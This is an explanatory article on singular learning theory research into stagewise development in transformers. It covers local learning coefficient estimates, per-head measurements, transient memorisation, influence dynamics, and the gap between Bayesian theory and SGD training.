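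Stages can still be "discrete" without speed and critical points, in the sense that training has an ordered sequence of periods, each with a different kind of change. The repeated runs support this. But individual structures can take more than one period to form. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed, and the previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM3 and LM4. The circuit therefore took three stages to form, which is closer to gradual construction than to the 2023 picture of structure appearing in a transition.

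The division into stages also covers the whole of training by construction, since every step falls between two boundaries. Any smooth curve that rises and falls has turning points, so finding stages in a run is weak evidence by itself that the model develops in stages. Better evidence is a close match between the boundaries and independent changes in the model. This match is much closer at step 900 than at the boundaries of LM5 or LR5, where the researchers found no significant change to mark the new stage.

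### How far the method shapes the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the tolerance for a slope near zero. These choices affect some boundaries more than others. Where the LLC changes from rising to falling, or the reverse, the slope has to pass through zero. Between two stages in which the LLC rises, or two in which it falls, the slope may only come close to zero, in which case the tolerance decides whether there is a boundary. By the signs in the table, four of the eight boundaries are of this second kind, including the well-supported one at step 900. When the researchers relaxed the tolerance for the regression model, they found several more candidate boundaries.

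A logarithmic time scale makes late changes look larger. The LLC rises about 75 times faster in LM2 than in LM5 when measured per training step, but only about 7 times faster when measured against the logarithm of time. On a linear time scale with the same tolerance, much more of late training could count as a plateau. The choice of scale does not move exact turning points, because the slope is zero at the same points on both scales.

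Smoothing matters most for small features such as LM3, where the LLC dips by 1.57 on a curve that rises by about 58 over the whole run. Heavier smoothing might remove the dip, but it appeared in all five seeds, so it is unlikely to be noise. LM5 split into further stages in only three of the five seeds. Because late LLC estimates for the language model are noisy, Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from the split.

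The LLC can also mark a boundary with no known meaning, as it did in a one-layer language model. The model's LLC estimate peaked at about step 400 and then fell, and the researchers did not investigate why. At the second boundary, at step 900, the model went through the same changes as the two-layer model, reaching its best bigram score and beginning to use token positions.

### What the theory does not yet explain

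The accompanying post calls applying the LLC throughout training a "slight sleight of hand", since the theory defines the quantity only at a minimum of the loss. The estimates were still stable when the pull towards the starting weights was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the current weights, but they have not identified such a function.

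The stages in which the LLC falls are harder to reconcile with Bayesian theory. The 2024 version presented them as a second type of posterior transition, towards a solution with similar loss and lower complexity. But the loss and the LLC both fall in LM3, LR3 and LR4, so both main terms of the free energy formula favour the later weights at every sample size, much as in grokking. Hoogland and colleagues later accepted that ideal Bayesian inference would not be expected to concentrate on the more complex solution first, and called a full account of these stages an open problem. The theory of deep linear networks does not explain them either, because it predicts that complexity only grows.

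The accompanying post nevertheless claims that the stages validate "a major prediction of SLT". This is too strong, because SLT's prediction is about the posterior and the experiments followed only single training runs. The experiments do show that an SLT-inspired measurement can detect meaningful changes in a transformer, which is useful even if the Bayesian explanation turns out to be wrong.

The paper's successive titles reflect uncertainty about this explanation. The 2024 title mentioned only a developmental landscape. A workshop version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, presented geometry as a way of detecting stages. The next title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, made a causal claim, although establishing a causal link was beyond the paper's stated scope. Hoogland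 and colleagues replaced "drives" with "and" in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and described the evidence for a link as "suggestive" in the abstract.

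## 2025 and 2026: explaining the stages, and the gap between theory and training

From late 2024 Hoogland's work focused less on when transitions occur and more on how training data produce a network's structure. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with AXRP host Daniel Filan, Hoogland described developmental interpretability, the study of how the geometry around a network's weights changes during training, as one part of a wider programme. Another part is the study of how the geometry at a single snapshot of a network depends on the data used to evaluate it, which doesn't require any transitions.

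In an early 2025 review of its first full year, Timaeus said it had verified basic predictions of SLT: that networks learn in stages, that the stages correspond to particular structures in the data, and that changes in local geometry reveal the stages. It added that this did not establish whether the methods would work on the largest models or improve safety.

By September 2025 the emphasis had shifted to data. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hoogland (2025) argued that data matter more than computing power or memory. The same architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. On this view, data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training selects the network's final algorithms.

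This makes the case for SLT less dependent on transitions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, for Bayesian learning, the theory gives an expected error on new data of about λ/n above the unavoidable error. That formula would be useful even if networks learned gradually.

Hoogland still gave transitions a prominent place in the talk, comparing a network to a zebrafish embryo whose cells branch into increasingly specialised types. Hoogland said that there are "logarithmically" fewer transitions than end states, and that studying the transitions therefore simplifies the problem. The count is right for a single path. If every branching produces two types, a cell passes through only ten branchings on its way to one of 1,024 final types. But the whole tree has 1,023 branchings, so studying transitions simplifies the problem only if the same few transitions combine to produce many outcomes.

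### Measuring single attention heads

The 2024 experiments estimated one LLC for a whole network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) froze every weight outside one attention head and estimated the LLC of that head. They also varied the data used to measure it. They studied the two-layer language model whose five stages Hoogland and colleagues had described.

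The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then separated. A clustering algorithm that grouped the curves by shape also sorted the heads by function, for example into induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. The match between curves and functions suggests that the LLC is a useful guide to structure, though Hoogland told Filan that many other techniques could probably sort the heads too.

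Predictions about code were a harder test. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on general text. They expected lower values for heads specialised in multigrams that are rare in code. Both predictions held. The opposite result would have been evidence against the claim that a head's LLC reflects what it has learned from particular data.

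The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on general text but different LLCs on code. Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn and found that the head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues also found a new circuit through these measurements. They measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which can handle only simple multigrams. During stage LM3, the LLCs of first-layer multigram heads began to fall while those of second-layer multigram heads rose. This suggested that the first layer was shifting from handling simple sequences to supporting the second layer. To check this, they blocked what the first-layer heads passed to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. Late in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets.

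These results are good evidence that data, geometry and function are connected. Like the 2024 experiments, they provide little evidence about Bayesian transitions. They also show that the network-wide stages are coarse, since individual heads developed at different times.

### Generalising first and memorising later

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off between loss and complexity more directly in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression problems like those in the 2024 study, but drew the hidden coefficients from a fixed list of M sets, called tasks. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and in one further version tasks never repeated.

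A transformer can solve these problems in two ways. It can memorise the M tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples seen so far. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method of estimating coefficients, which also works for tasks outside those M. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks for any finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

Transformers trained on few tasks went straight to memorising them. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. Those trained on 362 or more reached ridge regression and stayed there.

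The free energy formula explains the detour if memorising has the lower loss but the higher LLC, so that it has the lower free energy only when the number of samples, n, is large. More tasks should delay the switch, because the loss gap narrows and the complexity gap widens. Ignoring lower-order terms, for example, a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 10 put the switch at about 9,100 samples. Halving the loss gap and doubling the LLC gap moves it to about 42,600.

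The LLC estimates could have refuted this explanation. If memorising had been the simpler solution wherever the detour occurred, the formula would never have favoured ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues found that the LLC of memorising transformers rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression around the number of tasks at which the detour began. However, the LLC unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because those transformers had memorised the tasks incompletely. The value for ridge regression was also estimated from transformers that ended training at that solution, not from ones that passed through it and went on to memorise.

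The bigger mismatch is at high M. The formula implies that memorising is always favoured eventually, but above the threshold the transformers never moved from ridge regression to memorising. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, but could not tell which applied. The agreement is also only qualitative, because nobody has a formula for converting the number of samples in the theory into training steps.

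One rival explanation for similar detours does not involve a posterior. Carroll and colleagues describe Nguyen and Reddy's model of a classification task, in which a network uses its context first because it learns to do so faster than it memorises labels. Regularising the induction mechanism can then cause memorisation to replace it.

### How one example influences another

Hoogland conceived and led the third test, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The influence of one training example on another is the change in the second example's loss when the first gets slightly more weight in training. Standard methods calculate it once, for the finished network. Lee and colleagues predicted that influence would change during training, could switch between helpful and harmful, and could peak at transitions.

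Their argument uses the fact that influence is, apart from its sign, the covariance of the two examples' losses across the posterior. If a share π of the posterior is in one region and the rest is in another, the split adds this term to the covariance:

π(1 − π) × (difference in the first example's average loss between the regions) × (difference in the second's).

The factor π(1 − π) is 0.09 when 90% of the posterior is in one region and 0.25 when the two shares are equal, so the extra term is largest halfway through a Bayesian transition. It is also largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. Constant influence, or peaks unrelated to known changes in the network, would have counted against the prediction.

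Lee and colleagues first tested it in a small deep linear network that learned the features of eight objects. The network separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example helped it learn about sparrows during the first split and hindered it during the second. Influence peaked as each distinction formed. Retraining without the dog gave similar influence curves, although the published comparison uses the sampler settings that best matched retraining. Removing the dog for only 100 epochs had the largest effect when it coincided with a peak in influence.

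They then trained a 14-million-parameter language model and measured influence between repeated sequences of tokens. This influence rose sharply as induction heads formed. The heads' induction scores started to rise just before the influence did, so influence gave no early warning here.

The strongest evidence came from an intervention in a model with 3 million parameters. Lee and colleagues quadrupled the weight of induction patterns in the loss for 500 steps at a time. Without intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Starting the extra weight at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Applying it near the start of training delayed them or prevented them from forming stably. Influence measured in the unmodified run had indicated which periods would help.

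The case for distinct stages would have been much weaker if timing had made no difference. But an induction head needs another head in an earlier layer, so training on repetition too early might fail simply because that earlier head is missing. All the runs also shared one initialisation and one data order, which isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much the result varies between seeds.

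The predicted extra term requires a posterior divided between two regions, but the sampler used to measure influence stays near one checkpoint and may never visit the second region. A peak in measured influence is therefore not direct evidence of a Bayesian transition.

### Can Bayesian theory describe SGD?

All three tests treat training as Bayesian learning and check a prediction from SLT in a network trained by SGD or a similar method. Hoogland acknowledged in the FAR.AI talk that this leaves "some kind of gap", and Lee and colleagues call the gap their main theoretical limitation. Successful predictions make the Bayesian approximation more credible but don't show where it will fail. It may have failed when Carroll's transformers stayed with ridge regression.

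Exact Bayesian inference is not feasible for large networks, so closing the gap requires a theory of an algorithm that people can run. To explain stages, the theory would have to predict how long the algorithm takes to move between regions, as well as where it ends up.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) made progress on the second part by modelling the weights late in SGD training as a particle diffusing through a porous material. In their model, the distance the weights have moved after time t grows as t^(d/2λ), where d, the spectral dimension, describes how fast SGD spreads through the weight settings it can reach. For one small language model they reported λ = 32 and d = 21.4, which gives an exponent of about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for ordinary random motion. Ten times as many steps would then move the weights about 2.2 times as far, instead of 3.2 times.

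A curve of this form fitted most of their models well. However, they calculated d from the measured exponent and λ, so the fit shows that movement follows a power law but doesn't show that λ controls it. They also proved, under their assumptions, that d cannot exceed λ. Because of how they calculated d, checking that inequality amounts to checking that the exponent is at most 1/2.

Their main result is that, once SGD has settled, the probability of a weight setting in a region where λ is roughly constant is proportional to e^(−L/D), where L is its loss and D measures how freely the weights move. The Bayesian posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−nL). Both favour low loss, but how strongly SGD favours it depends on how accessible the region is.

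To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on an artificial dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. One cluster had a higher probability under SGD than under the sampled posterior. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions almost matched. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much distributions differ, was 0.009. They chose the correction's length scale by comparing its predictions with the SGD results, so some of this agreement comes from fitting.

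The result assumes large batches, weights near a critical point, a steady state and a locally constant λ. The paper states that λ tends to be constant away from phase transitions, so the theorem applies between transitions but not during them. A steady state also doesn't show how the network reached it, so even if SGD and Bayesian inference agreed exactly at the end of training, they could have passed through different stages.

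Hennick and De Baerdemacker's ICLR 2026 abstract is more cautious than the earlier one. It limits the result to "vanilla" SGD and qualifies the steady state with "if it exists". The theory does not fully cover Adam, the adaptive optimiser used, along with its variants, to train most language models.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how singularities affect SGD-like motion among weights that fit the training data perfectly, when the learning rate is small. It leaves open whether a similar theory could cover weights that fit the data only approximately, which is the usual situation during training.

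### Stages without a posterior

Some networks learn in stages for reasons that researchers can derive from gradient descent alone. The best-understood case is the deep linear network, which Andrew Saxe and colleagues analysed and Lee and colleagues used as their toy model. The correlations between inputs and outputs in the data can be broken down into separate patterns, each with a strength s. If the network starts with small weights and learns in small steps, the amount g that it has learned of each pattern follows

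g(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀),

where g₀ is the starting value and τ sets the time scale. Each pattern is learned slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as g approaches s. Stronger patterns come first, which is why the network separates animals from plants before dogs from cats.

The starting weights determine how distinct the stages are. For one pattern of strength 2 and another of strength 1, the formula gives these times, in units of τ, for learning to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete:

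| Starting value g₀ | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.77 to 1.87 | 1.20 to 3.40 |
| 0.000001 | 3.08 to 4.18 | 5.81 to 8.01 |

The two periods overlap in the first case, but a clear pause separates them in the second, because a smaller starting value delays each rise without slowing it. During the pause, the network is near a saddle point, where it has learned one pattern and barely begun the next. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

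This weakens the toy experiment as evidence for SLT. Lee and colleagues also derived how the influence between examples changes from the formula above, without using a posterior, and obtained much the same curves. The experiment confirms that influence follows the stages, but it can't show that Bayesian transitions cause them.

The idea that data determine the order of learning is also older than the use of SLT in deep learning. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, who argued in 2004 that properties that vary together in the data trigger "waves of differentiation" in a network. The data-centred version of Hoogland's position therefore shares much of its explanation with theories that don't use a posterior.

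SLT's advantage is its generality. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers have found a progression from simple to complex solutions in several kinds of model, but that each analysis defines complexity differently and none covers deep learning in general. The LLC can be estimated in any of these models. The deep linear formula also can't explain the detour in Carroll's transformers, because under that formula a network keeps every pattern it learns.

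### When many transitions look smooth

The deep linear formula also shows how transitions could become too frequent to study, a risk that Hoogland and his co-authors listed in 2023. If the data contain thousands of patterns of similar strength, their periods of rapid learning overlap, leaving no pauses between stages.

Measuring the LLC of single heads is a partial answer, since it can separate changes that the network-wide LLC combines. But researchers choose which parts to measure, and a transition may involve more than one head. Murfet has suggested that critical points may dominate the path of training in larger systems even without clear plateaus. That may be right, but it is much harder to test because critical points are much harder to identify without plateaus.

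Some evidence from language models points to gradual change. In the Pythia models, Lee and colleagues saw influence between induction patterns begin to strengthen by about step 128 and continue for some 30,000 steps. They also describe the induction circuit as emerging gradually in the unmodified model from their intervention experiment.

The choice of metric can also create an apparent jump. Suppose a task counts as solved only if a model gets ten tokens right in a row, and its errors are independent. Raising its accuracy on each token from 80 to 95 per cent raises its success rate from 11 to 60 per cent. A sudden gain on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a transition inside the network.
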